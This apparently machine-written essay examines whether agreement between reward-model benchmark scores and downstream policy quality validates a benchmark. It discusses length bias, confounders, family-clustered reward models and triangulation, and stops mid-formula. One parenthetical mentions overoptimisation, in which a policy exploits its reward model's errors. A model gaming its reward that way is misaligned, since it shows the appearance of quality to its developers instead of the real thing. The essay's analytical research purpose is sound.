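# When agreement between a reward model benchmark and downstream results counts as validation

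## Reward models, their benchmarks and the outcomes they are meant to predict

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to pick out good responses or to train a language model to write more responses like them. Training with a bad reward model tends to produce a bad language model, so developers first test the reward model on a reward benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses in which the better and worse responses are already known.

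People who build reward model benchmarks often defend them by showing that reward models with higher scores led to better language models. They conclude that the benchmark measures something that matters. A benchmark that failed this check would be hard to defend, but passing it is less conclusive than it looks, because a preference for long or polished answers can raise both the benchmark score and the downstream results.

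### Training and using a reward model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models matter most where no program can check the answers. Lambert describes their scores as at best a proxy for the real objective.

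The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x, a response that a human (or another model) chose, and one that they rejected. The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the scores r:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The chance that the higher-scoring response is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

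Once the reward model exists, there are three common ways to use it. The language model on the receiving end is the policy.

In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights don't change.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change the policy's weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. This penalty keeps the policy from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and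 rescales. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 7.4, whether the point came from a correct answer or an extra paragraph.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It replaces the reward r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·log(π/π_ref), which is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but one can be used to create the pairs. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, used the highest-reward response as the chosen one, and drew the rejected one from a random position in the reward ranking.

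### What a reward benchmark measures

One question from a current benchmark gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. One response works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute. Another decides that 80° is more than 90° and concludes that it is obtuse. The reward model scores each response separately. If the acute answer gets the higher score, the pair counts as a win, and the benchmark accuracy is the percentage of wins. This is the scoring rule that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) set out in *RewardBench*, the first widely used reward benchmark. Random scores would give 50%. (The triangle comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, where three wrong answers accompany each right one on most questions and chance is 25%.)

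Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which makes it easy to compare reward models whose scores are on different scales. But it also discards information that PPO uses.

Running a benchmark takes far less time and compute than training a policy with the reward model. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run theirs on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. A developer comparing ten candidate reward models would need ten such runs, plus more to search over training settings. Frick and colleagues call the full test "prohibitively expensive". *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes the "proxy gap", the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, as a recurring challenge.

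### The table behind every validation study

Testing whether a benchmark score predicts downstream results requires measuring those results for a few reward models, which takes much more work than running the benchmark. The study's data then form a table with one row per reward model and columns for its benchmark score and its downstream outcome. The downstream outcome is the measured quality of a policy's outputs after someone has used that reward model on the policy.

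Frick and colleagues built such a table from nine reward models. They used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, kept the rest of the procedure the same, and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The Arena Score is a Bradley–Terry rating computed from 12,190 votes. They tried many measures for the benchmark column; the one below is accuracy at telling correct from incorrect responses, averaged over five test sets.

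| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Arena Score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

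The best reward model on the benchmark produced the best policy, but InternLM2-20B-Reward, which ranked third, produced a policy near the bottom. The Arena Scores are uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so the last four rows are tied. The untrained Llama model scored 1178, so training with these four reward models did not measurably improve it.

This table draws on thousands of votes and test pairs, but it has only nine rows, so any correlation between its columns has a sample size of nine. More votes would make each Arena Score more precise but would not increase that sample size.

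Two correlation coefficients turn up throughout this literature. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each row, take the distance of the benchmark score from its average and the distance of the outcome from its average, and multiply them. Add up the products and divide by the square root of (the sum of squared benchmark distances × the sum of squared outcome distances). The result runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it measures only whether the two columns put the reward models in the same order. Without ties it reduces to

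ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a reward model's two ranks and n is the number of reward models. Here are five invented ones, with the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent as the outcome:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Ranks (1 = lowest) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 62 | 48 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| W | 68 | 55 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| X | 71 | 51 | 3 and 2 | 1 |
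| Y | 77 | 60 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Z′ | 85 | 57 | 5 and 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. Pearson's r for the same rows is 0.76. If V were a broken reward model with 20% accuracy and a 20% win rate, the ranks and ρ would not change, but r would rise to 0.97, almost entirely because of that one row. A ρ of 0.80 is also fairly weak evidence with only five rows. Of the 120 possible orders of five win rates, 8 give a ρ of 0.80 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in fifteen.

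*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogue, reports a correlation of ρ = 0.700 between its ranking and best-of-n results (p = 0.036), compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2 (p = 0.067). Both p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models. Only PRMB's is below the customary 0.05, but a difference of 0.067 between correlations on so few reward models is weak ground for preferring one benchmark to the other.

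### Four quantities, and how one of them can mislead

Four letters will save a good deal of repetition.

- B is the benchmark score of a reward model.
- D is the downstream outcome of the policy it produced.
- Q is the target quality, the property that the reward model ought to reward, such as correctness or helpfulness. In a table of reward models, a row's Q is how well that reward model's scores follow this property.
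- Z is a confounder: something other than Q that affects both B and D. A row's Z might be how strongly that reward model's scores favour length.

B and D are numbers in the table. Q is not, and Z appears only if someone has taken the trouble to measure it. Two different structures can produce the same correlation between B and D:

Hoped for: B ← Q → D  
Rival: B ← Z → D

In the first structure, reward models that score answers by quality do well on the benchmark and also train good policies. In the second, reward models that score long answers higher do well on the benchmark because its better answers tend to be longer. They train long-winded policies, which do well downstream because the judge also tends to score long answers higher. Both structures can operate at once, and presumably often do.

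A preference for longer responses can make benchmark accuracy correlate perfectly with downstream win rate, even when the reward models judge quality equally well. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 70% of a benchmark's pairs, and five reward models would each score 75% if length played no part. They differ only in a length preference z, which adds z points of accuracy on pairs where the longer response is better and subtracts z points where it is worse. Benchmark accuracy is then 0.7(75 + z) + 0.3(75 − z) = 75 + 0.4z. Suppose also that each point of z makes the resulting policy wordier and raises its win rate by half a point, starting from 50%. With z at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the accuracies are 75, 77, 79, 81 and 83, and the win rates are 50, 52.5, 55, 57.5 and 60. The Pearson and rank correlations are both 1. If the longer response were better in only half the pairs, all five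 reward models would score 75% and the benchmark could not predict which policy would have the higher win rate.

There is experimental evidence for the arrow from length to the outcome. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO with an ordinary reward model and then with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. On a set of web questions, language-model judges preferred the first policy to the starting model 58% of the time and the length-only policy to the starting model 56% of the time. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 63% and 64%. The judges' preferences depended on more than length, though. Keeping the longest of eight responses sampled from the starting model gave a win rate of 48% on the web questions, even though these responses were longer than those of the length-only policy. Singhal and colleagues guess that optimizing for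 length under a KL penalty makes the policy's answers more descriptive. Whatever the explanation, a reward that took no account of correctness did about as well as a learned one on this measure of D.

### Length bias inside one reward model, and differences between reward models

The claim that reward models favour long answers does not by itself imply that length explains the correlation between B and D, because the two claims concern different tables.

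Length bias in a single reward model is measured across responses, with each response as one data point. Singhal and colleagues found correlations between length and reward of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 in reward models for three datasets, and *PIKA* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also treats length as a confounder, but within the training of one reward model, where annotators' preference for longer answers can make length hard to separate from quality. In a validation study, each data point is a reward model, so a bias that every reward model has to the same degree adds the same amount to every B, or to every D, and leaves both correlation coefficients unchanged.

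A little algebra makes the condition exact. Suppose that B = aQ + bZ and D = cQ + dZ, each plus some unrelated noise. The covariance, which gives the correlation its sign, is then

Cov(B, D) = ac·Var(Q) + bd·Var(Z) + (ad + bc)·Cov(Q, Z)

where the variances and covariances run across reward models. If all of them favour length equally, Var(Z) and Cov(Q, Z) are both zero and only the first term is left. For length to drive the correlation, reward models must differ in how much they favour it.

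They differ in kind as well as degree. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five reward models scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. It then repeated the measurement after a language model had lengthened the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 while keeping the same answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer (%) | Accuracy, verbose correct answer (%) | Change |
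|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

The older DeBERTa model distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to these problems only when the correct answer is also the longer one. The four newer models tend to favor shorter answers, which Fein and colleagues link to efforts to train length bias out of them. Such differences between reward models can affect the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised rewards by making outputs longer, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

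So Var(Z) is not zero, and length is a possible confounder in any validation study that mixes reward models like these. It can hide real agreement between B and D instead of inflating their correlation. This can happen when Cov(Q, Z) is negative, as in the table above, where the reward model that favors length most is also the worst at the mathematics. Z can also be hard to measure, because it can depend on the responses being scored. Skywork-Llama-8B gives verbose solutions lower scores in mathematics, but its scores rise with length across the varied responses of RewardBench 2, with a Spearman correlation of 0.267.

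## What a raw correlation with outcomes shows, and what else could explain it

The usual defence of a reward benchmark is a short argument:

1. Reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better downstream outcomes, so B correlates with D.
2. The downstream outcomes measure the target quality, so D is a good stand-in for Q.
3. Therefore the benchmark measures the target quality.

Validation studies put most of their work into showing that B correlates with D. But even if D is a decent measure of Q, the conclusion doesn't follow, because correlations don't chain. If B correlates 0.7 with D, and D correlates 0.7 with Q, the correlation between B and Q can lie anywhere from −0.02 to 1. B and D may have in common just the part of D that has nothing to do with Q. The lower limit is

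r(B,Q) ≥ r(B,D)·r(D,Q) − √{[1 − r(B,D)²]·[1 − r(D,Q)²]}

A high correlation with outcomes is useful because, when D also correlates highly with Q, it limits how low the correlation between B and Q can be. If the correlation is 0.87 between B and D and 0.8 between D and Q, then B and Q must correlate by at least 0.40. However, the 0.8 has to come from separate evidence about the outcome measure, which adding reward models to the table will not provide.

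Personnel psychologists faced this problem before reward models existed. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) discusses how the US armed services had validated their aptitude test against grades in military training. Those grades came mostly from written tests, so a written aptitude test could predict them without predicting how well a recruit would do the job. The Council concluded that such a study depends "first and foremost" on the validity of the criterion, which is the field's term for the outcome measure, and only secondarily on the strength of the correlation.

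### The two RewardBench 2 experiments

Malik and colleagues validated RewardBench 2 in two ways, with very different results. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model with instruction tuning but no preference training. They then selected the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The prompts came from seven tests: two of mathematics and one each of programming, exact instruction following, obscure facts, mixed reasoning and open-ended requests. Average benchmark score and average best-of-n result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

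Malik and colleagues also tried generating responses with stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were then correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. Using a weaker model is a sensible way to get a signal, but it means that the 0.87 correlation applies to a policy that produces many wrong answers.

In the other experiment, they ran PPO on the same starting model with each of 17 reward models. They measured each policy on nine tasks, where the starting model scored 54.1. The table groups the runs.

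| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, training prompts match PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, training prompts differ from PPO prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

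The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies scored within 1.2 points of one another. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. Malik and colleagues kept the best checkpoint over several training settings for each reward model, which may have reduced some of the differences between policies.

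Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones have the highest benchmark scores and best-of-n results, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause this problem. A weaker KL penalty did not eliminate the gap. The original RewardBench has the same problem, since the five reward models in the bottom two rows have its five highest scores.

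The correlation across the 17 PPO runs depends heavily on three reward models trained on flipped preferences. The published rows give a Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result of 0.72 for all 17 runs, 0.21 without the worst of the three, and −0.72 without any of them. The best-of-n correlation for the same 17 reward models changes less, falling from 0.91 to 0.65 without the three. Malik and colleagues included them as controls, and a benchmark ought to detect such models, but developers don't need a benchmark to avoid them. The 113 reward models in the larger experiment also cover a wide range of scores, and the correlation of 0.87 would presumably be lower among serious candidates.

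### How a common cause produces the correlation

Put B, D and Z on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

B = 0.8Z + e  
D = 0.8Z + f

where e and f are noise, unrelated to Z and to each other. Target quality contributes to neither. The correlation between B and D is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which would pass for a good validation result in this literature.

If Q also contributes and is unrelated to Z, the two contributions add. A correlation of 0.64 could then come entirely from Q, entirely from Z, or half from each, in which case B and D would each correlate at about 0.57 with both Q and Z. A larger sample of reward models would make the estimate of 0.64 more precise but would not help distinguish these cases.

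For Z alone to produce the 0.87 correlation between B and D, each would have to correlate about 0.93 with Z. Correlations that strong are implausible for response length, but less so for something as broad as the underlying model's general capability.

### Candidates for the common cause

Response length is often suspected of explaining such a correlation, and reward scores do still correlate with length. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found a Spearman correlation between reward and length of 0.61 for the older DeBERTa reward model and 0.37 for a much newer one from the Allen Institute for AI. These figures pool responses to different prompts. The correlation is weaker among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n compares. With 64 candidates per prompt, its average size across five reward models was only 0.10. When Fein and colleagues removed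 a length-related direction from the reward models' internal activations, that average fell to 0.04 and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models.

Length is a poor explanation of the 0.87 correlation because six of the seven best-of-n tests check answers against a key or a program. A judge's bias toward long answers can affect only the seventh, AlpacaEval 2. Length is a better explanation when people or a language model judge the answers, especially after PPO, which can keep making the policy's answers longer. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the smaller reward model encouraged longer outputs, and these were probably the main source of its gains on ArenaHard, which uses a language model as the judge.

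Reward models can also favour particular writing styles. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of that model's writing relative to the others', and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

General capability, which could raise both benchmark scores and outcomes, is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Malik and colleagues used the same training data to build reward models on different Llama models. The one built on the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 72.8, and the one built on the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 76.1. Larger reward models can also lead to better outcomes. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the largest reward model gave the best ArenaHard results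 even after adjustment for style, although a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to better results. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a reward benchmark covering 49 kinds of real-world request, also tested ordinary language models as judges. How well these models judged responses correlated 0.64 with their standing on Chatbot Arena.

Capability is an awkward confounder because a reward model that understands mathematics better should also judge mathematical answers better, so part of capability's influence runs through Q. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the benchmark adds any information to a ranking of base models by strength. *Safetywashing* (2024) offers a way to find out, developed for AI safety benchmarks. It gives each model a capability score, which is the first principal component of the models' scores on several capability tests, or the weighted combination along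 which the models differ most. It then computes the Spearman correlation between this capability score and the benchmark across models, and does the same with training compute. For a reward model benchmark, one could give each reward model the capability score of its base model.

A cruder check uses the published RewardBench 2 rows. The nine reward models in the top row of the table all started from 8-billion-parameter Tulu models, and their benchmark scores correlate 0.71 with their best-of-n results. Differences between base models therefore cannot fully explain the overall correlation. This evidence is weak, though, because dropping the lowest-scoring model reduces the correlation to 0.35 across the remaining eight.

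Shared lineage can strengthen or weaken the correlation. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models ranked text from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. If a benchmark takes most of its better responses from one model family and the policy belongs to that family, reward models from the same family would gain on both B and D. RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by drawing responses from 20 models. In its PPO experiment, a matching lineage raised D without raising B, which weakened the correlation.

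Overlap between benchmark prompts and downstream test prompts is easier to prevent. Many benchmarks, including the correctness half of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations, reuse questions from the tests on which developers later evaluate policies. If those questions were in a reward model's training data, they can raise both its benchmark score and its downstream results. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues found no overlap with twenty common downstream tests. They also found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, possibly because those developers had tuned their models to the old one.

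### Criterion contamination

The outcome measure may share the benchmark's bias. Psychologists use the term "criterion contamination" when an outcome measure, or criterion, picks up something it isn't supposed to measure. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more highly. The test will predict the rating even if it has no bearing on the decisions. According to the National Research Council, contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor also correlates with the predictor. In the terms used here, that factor is a Z with an arrow to both B and D.

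A benchmark can correlate with downstream results because the same judge scores both. For *RMB*, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 grade responses on a five-point scale and used those grades to build the benchmark's better and worse answers. They validated the benchmark by having reward models choose among five responses and scoring the choices on external tests. One of these tests was Arena-Hard, whose standard judge is also a GPT-4 model. If GPT-4 overrates a certain style of answer, reward models that favour that style will do well on both *RMB* and Arena-Hard.

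It is hard to tell how much this matters. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-4 labels on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs, but people often agree with one another at about the same rate. Zhou and colleagues also found positive correlations with results on MixEval. GPT-4's preferences are much less likely to explain those correlations, because MixEval draws on questions with known answers.

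A criterion can also leave out something important, which the Council calls criterion deficiency. The two parts of RewardBench 2 that test staying on topic and treating equally good answers equally correlate relatively weakly with best-of-n results. Malik and colleagues point out that none of their downstream tests directly exercises these skills. The weak correlations may therefore be due to what the downstream tests leave out.

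### Reward models come in families

Malik and colleagues trained many of the 113 reward models in the best-of-n experiment using a handful of base models and two main sets of preference data, in various combinations. Reward models that share a base model and data tend to share strengths and mistakes, so the 113 models are not 113 independent pieces of evidence.

Ordinary language models that are related tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard, the rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. On another leaderboard, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

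The effect on a validation study can be large. Suppose there are 100 reward models in ten families of ten, B and D are actually unrelated, and two reward models from the same family correlate 0.8 on both B and D. The sampling variance of the correlation between B and D is then roughly 1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.76 times what it would be if the reward models were independent, so the 100 reward models provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. With 15 independent reward models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, in about one study in seven, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 with 100.

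A cluster bootstrap takes the families into account. In the version that Deen and de Rooij (2019), in *ClusterBootstrap*, describe for repeated measurements on the same people, the procedure draws whole people instead of single measurements. For reward models it would go like this:

1. Sort the reward models into families.
2. If there are G families, draw G of them at random with replacement. Each time a family comes up, include all its reward models.
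3. Compute the correlation between B and D in the resulting table.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and sort the results. The 125th and the 4,875th are the ends of a 95% interval.

The researcher should define the model families before looking at any correlations. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) did this for language models, requiring each family to have at least three members from the same organisation with a shared series name. It found that the correlation within one family was 0.90 on one score and 0.556 on another, so an estimate of how alike related models are on one measure may not hold on another.

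The method can fail when there are few families, as with the 17 PPO runs. Their reward models started from only three models: Tulu 3 8B SFT (12 reward models), a later Tulu version (2) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3). Drawing three times from these families, with replacement, has 27 equally likely outcomes. In 19 of them the Tulu SFT family appears at least once, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result lies between 0.6 and 0.9. In the other 8 it lies below −0.8. An interval covering both groups would give a developer almost no information, which reflects how little 17 runs from three starting models can establish about other starting models.

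Deen and de Rooij note that the cluster bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty in small samples. Having many families does not always solve the problem. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) warns that related regression methods can give intervals that are far too narrow when one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest. Collections of reward models often have this imbalance, since one laboratory may contribute dozens of variants.

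### Choosing among many correlations

The strength of a reported correlation also depends on which measure the researchers chose. *Personalized RewardBench* gives four measures of agreement between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-n results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is 0.92, while Spearman's ρ is 0.26. For PPO, the figures are 0.93 and 0.37. NDCG gives most weight to the top of the ranking and does not fall to zero when two rankings are unrelated. A rival benchmark in the same comparison has an NDCG of 0.66 with a ρ of only 0.09. The paper reports all four measures, and its benchmark scores higher than its rivals on each, but a reader who saw only the 0.92 would overestimate how closely the rankings agree.

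The scoring method can matter just as much. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, where this correlation was 0.37, a score that also counted the soundness of the reasons had a correlation of 0.95. That score may be much better, but the gap may also reflect the narrow range of accuracies on that benchmark, which all fell between 73% and 76% and so left little variation to correlate with any outcome.

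Trying many measures and reporting the best one inflates the correlation, even when every measure is unrelated to downstream results. With nine reward models, such a measure will reach a Pearson correlation of 0.58 or more about one time in twenty. If researchers try 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets there is 64%. Real measures overlap, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it occurs whenever researchers choose and validate the measure on the same reward models. They can avoid it by choosing the measure on some families of reward models and reporting its correlation on others.

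### When prediction is enough

A developer who only wants to pick a reward model may feel that the reason for the correlation doesn't matter, because the benchmark is useful as long as high-scoring models lead to good outcomes.

A developer can rely on a benchmark's correlation with outcomes without knowing what explains it, as long as their policy and prompts are similar to those in the validation study and they use the reward model in the same way and measure the same outcome. For example, someone who plans to sample 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT and cares about the tests that Malik and colleagues used can rely on RewardBench 2 without knowing whether its scores reflect good judgement or a strong base model.

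The prediction can fail when the setup changes. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, also performed best in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, however, it produced a policy that scored 54.5, the worst result among the 14 reward models whose training preferences had not been flipped. A reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to a base model from their own lineage, instead of using the reward model itself. That advice is sensible, but it goes beyond prediction because it assumes that the recipe causes the good results.

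A new outcome measure can have the same effect. If B predicts a judge's preferences only because both reward length, the correlation will disappear once the judge stops doing so. The prediction also becomes less reliable when developers start training reward models to raise B, because increasing Z may be the easiest way to do it. (Overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits the errors of its reward model, is a further problem.)

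Conversely, a benchmark might measure a reward model's judgement of quality very well and still be a poor guide to the results of training with PPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful, whereas some errors do no damage in policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, and some even help. Versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm usually correlated better with the trained models' performance, though the correlation could still be weak. The nine reward models on the RewardBench 2 plateau may be an example, since some were much better than others at picking out the right response, yet the policies trained with them were about equally good.

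## Triangulation: when agreement among several outcome measures adds evidence

A developer who suspects that an outcome measure shares a bias with the benchmark can add another measure that doesn't share it. If the first win rates came from a judge that favours long answers, a second judge with the same bias will tend to confirm them. The benchmark will then look better validated without being any more likely to measure quality. A test that checks answers against a key is more useful here, because writing more doesn't raise a policy's score.

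Researchers call the deliberate use of such differences triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as strengthening a causal inference by integrating results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. They require the approaches to address the same question, and they ask researchers to name the main biases of each approach and, where possible, the direction of each bias. Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions, because the approaches are then unlikely to all give the same wrong answer.

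Triangulation tests whether a reward benchmark B measures the target quality Q by comparing B separately with several outcome measures, D₁, D₂ and D₃. Each of these is a plausible measure of Q, and each is likely to go wrong for a different reason.

### Why replication and averaging are not enough

Replication repeats a study with the same kind of outcome measure, perhaps with new prompts, more votes or new reward models. This protects against chance results. But combining estimates from one method may remove some error while leaving the method's consistent bias in place, as Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024) point out in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*.

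Averaging outcome measures can make a validation result more misleading. Suppose that four outcome measures contain no information about quality. Each correlates 0.6 with length preference Z and is otherwise independent noise, while B correlates 0.8 with Z. B then correlates 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with each measure. Averaging the four cancels some of the noise but none of the length preference, so B's correlation with the average rises to 0.67. This higher correlation is still no evidence that B measures quality.

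This worry is small for the best-of-n average that RewardBench 2 correlates with its scores, because that average comes mostly from checked answers. Even so, an average can't show whether the two kinds of measure agree. Separate correlations for the checked tests and the one judged test would have shown this.

Lawlor and colleagues also don't count running several statistical analyses on one dataset as triangulation, because the same measurement errors affect them all. A Pearson correlation, a rank correlation and a style-controlled rating computed from the same votes are a useful check on the statistics, but they aren't triangulation.

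Lawlor and colleagues give an example in which replication would probably have misled. In Britain, breastfed children tend to have a lower body mass index (BMI), but better-off mothers also breastfeed more, so studies of more British cohorts would presumably have kept finding the same association. In a group of low- and middle-income countries where breastfeeding was not notably linked to wealth, or was more common among poorer mothers, it was not associated with BMI. A trial in Belarus randomised 17,046 mothers to breastfeeding promotion or usual care and found no effect on their children's BMI at age six or eleven. In the British data, breastfeeding was also associated with a lower chance of pigeons at home, which it could not plausibly cause, about as strongly as with a lower chance of childhood obesity.

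### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule measures how much evidence agreement adds. The odds that a hypothesis is true, after some evidence, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that we can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence together when the pieces are independent of one another both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

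Suppose three outcome measures each agree with a benchmark with probability 0.9 if the benchmark is valid and 0.4 if it isn't. One agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which raises the probability that the benchmark is valid from 0.5 to 0.69. If the measures' errors are independent, three agreements have a combined ratio of 2.25³ ≈ 11.4, which raises the probability to 0.92. If one shared bias makes all three measures move together, the probability stays at 0.69 after the second and third agreements.

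A developer will usually be unsure which case applies, so the table gives the probability of validity after three agreements for different chances that the three measures move together.

| Chance that the three measures move together | Probability that the benchmark is valid |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Adding measures of the same kind doesn't remove this doubt. With five agreeing measures, the probability would be 0.98 if their errors were certain to be independent. With a 20% chance that all of them move together, it is 0.88, and more agreeing measures would not raise it.

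The direction of a measure's bias matters as much as its independence. If an invalid benchmark rewards length, a judge that also rewards length might agree with it 80% of the time, and a measure that penalises length only 20% of the time. If both would agree with a valid benchmark 90% of the time, agreement has a likelihood ratio in favour of validity of 1.125 for the judge and 4.5 for the other measure. Agreement from thirteen such judges, all independent, would be needed to provide as much evidence as agreement from that one measure.

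Philosophers of science have asked whether varied evidence always beats repetition. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, call the claim that it does the variety-of-evidence thesis, and the same two philosophers found exceptions to it. In the model that Bovens and Hartmann set out in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it ignores the facts and gives a positive report with probability a. Two positive reports from different instruments confirm a hypothesis more than two from the same instrument only when

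(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2

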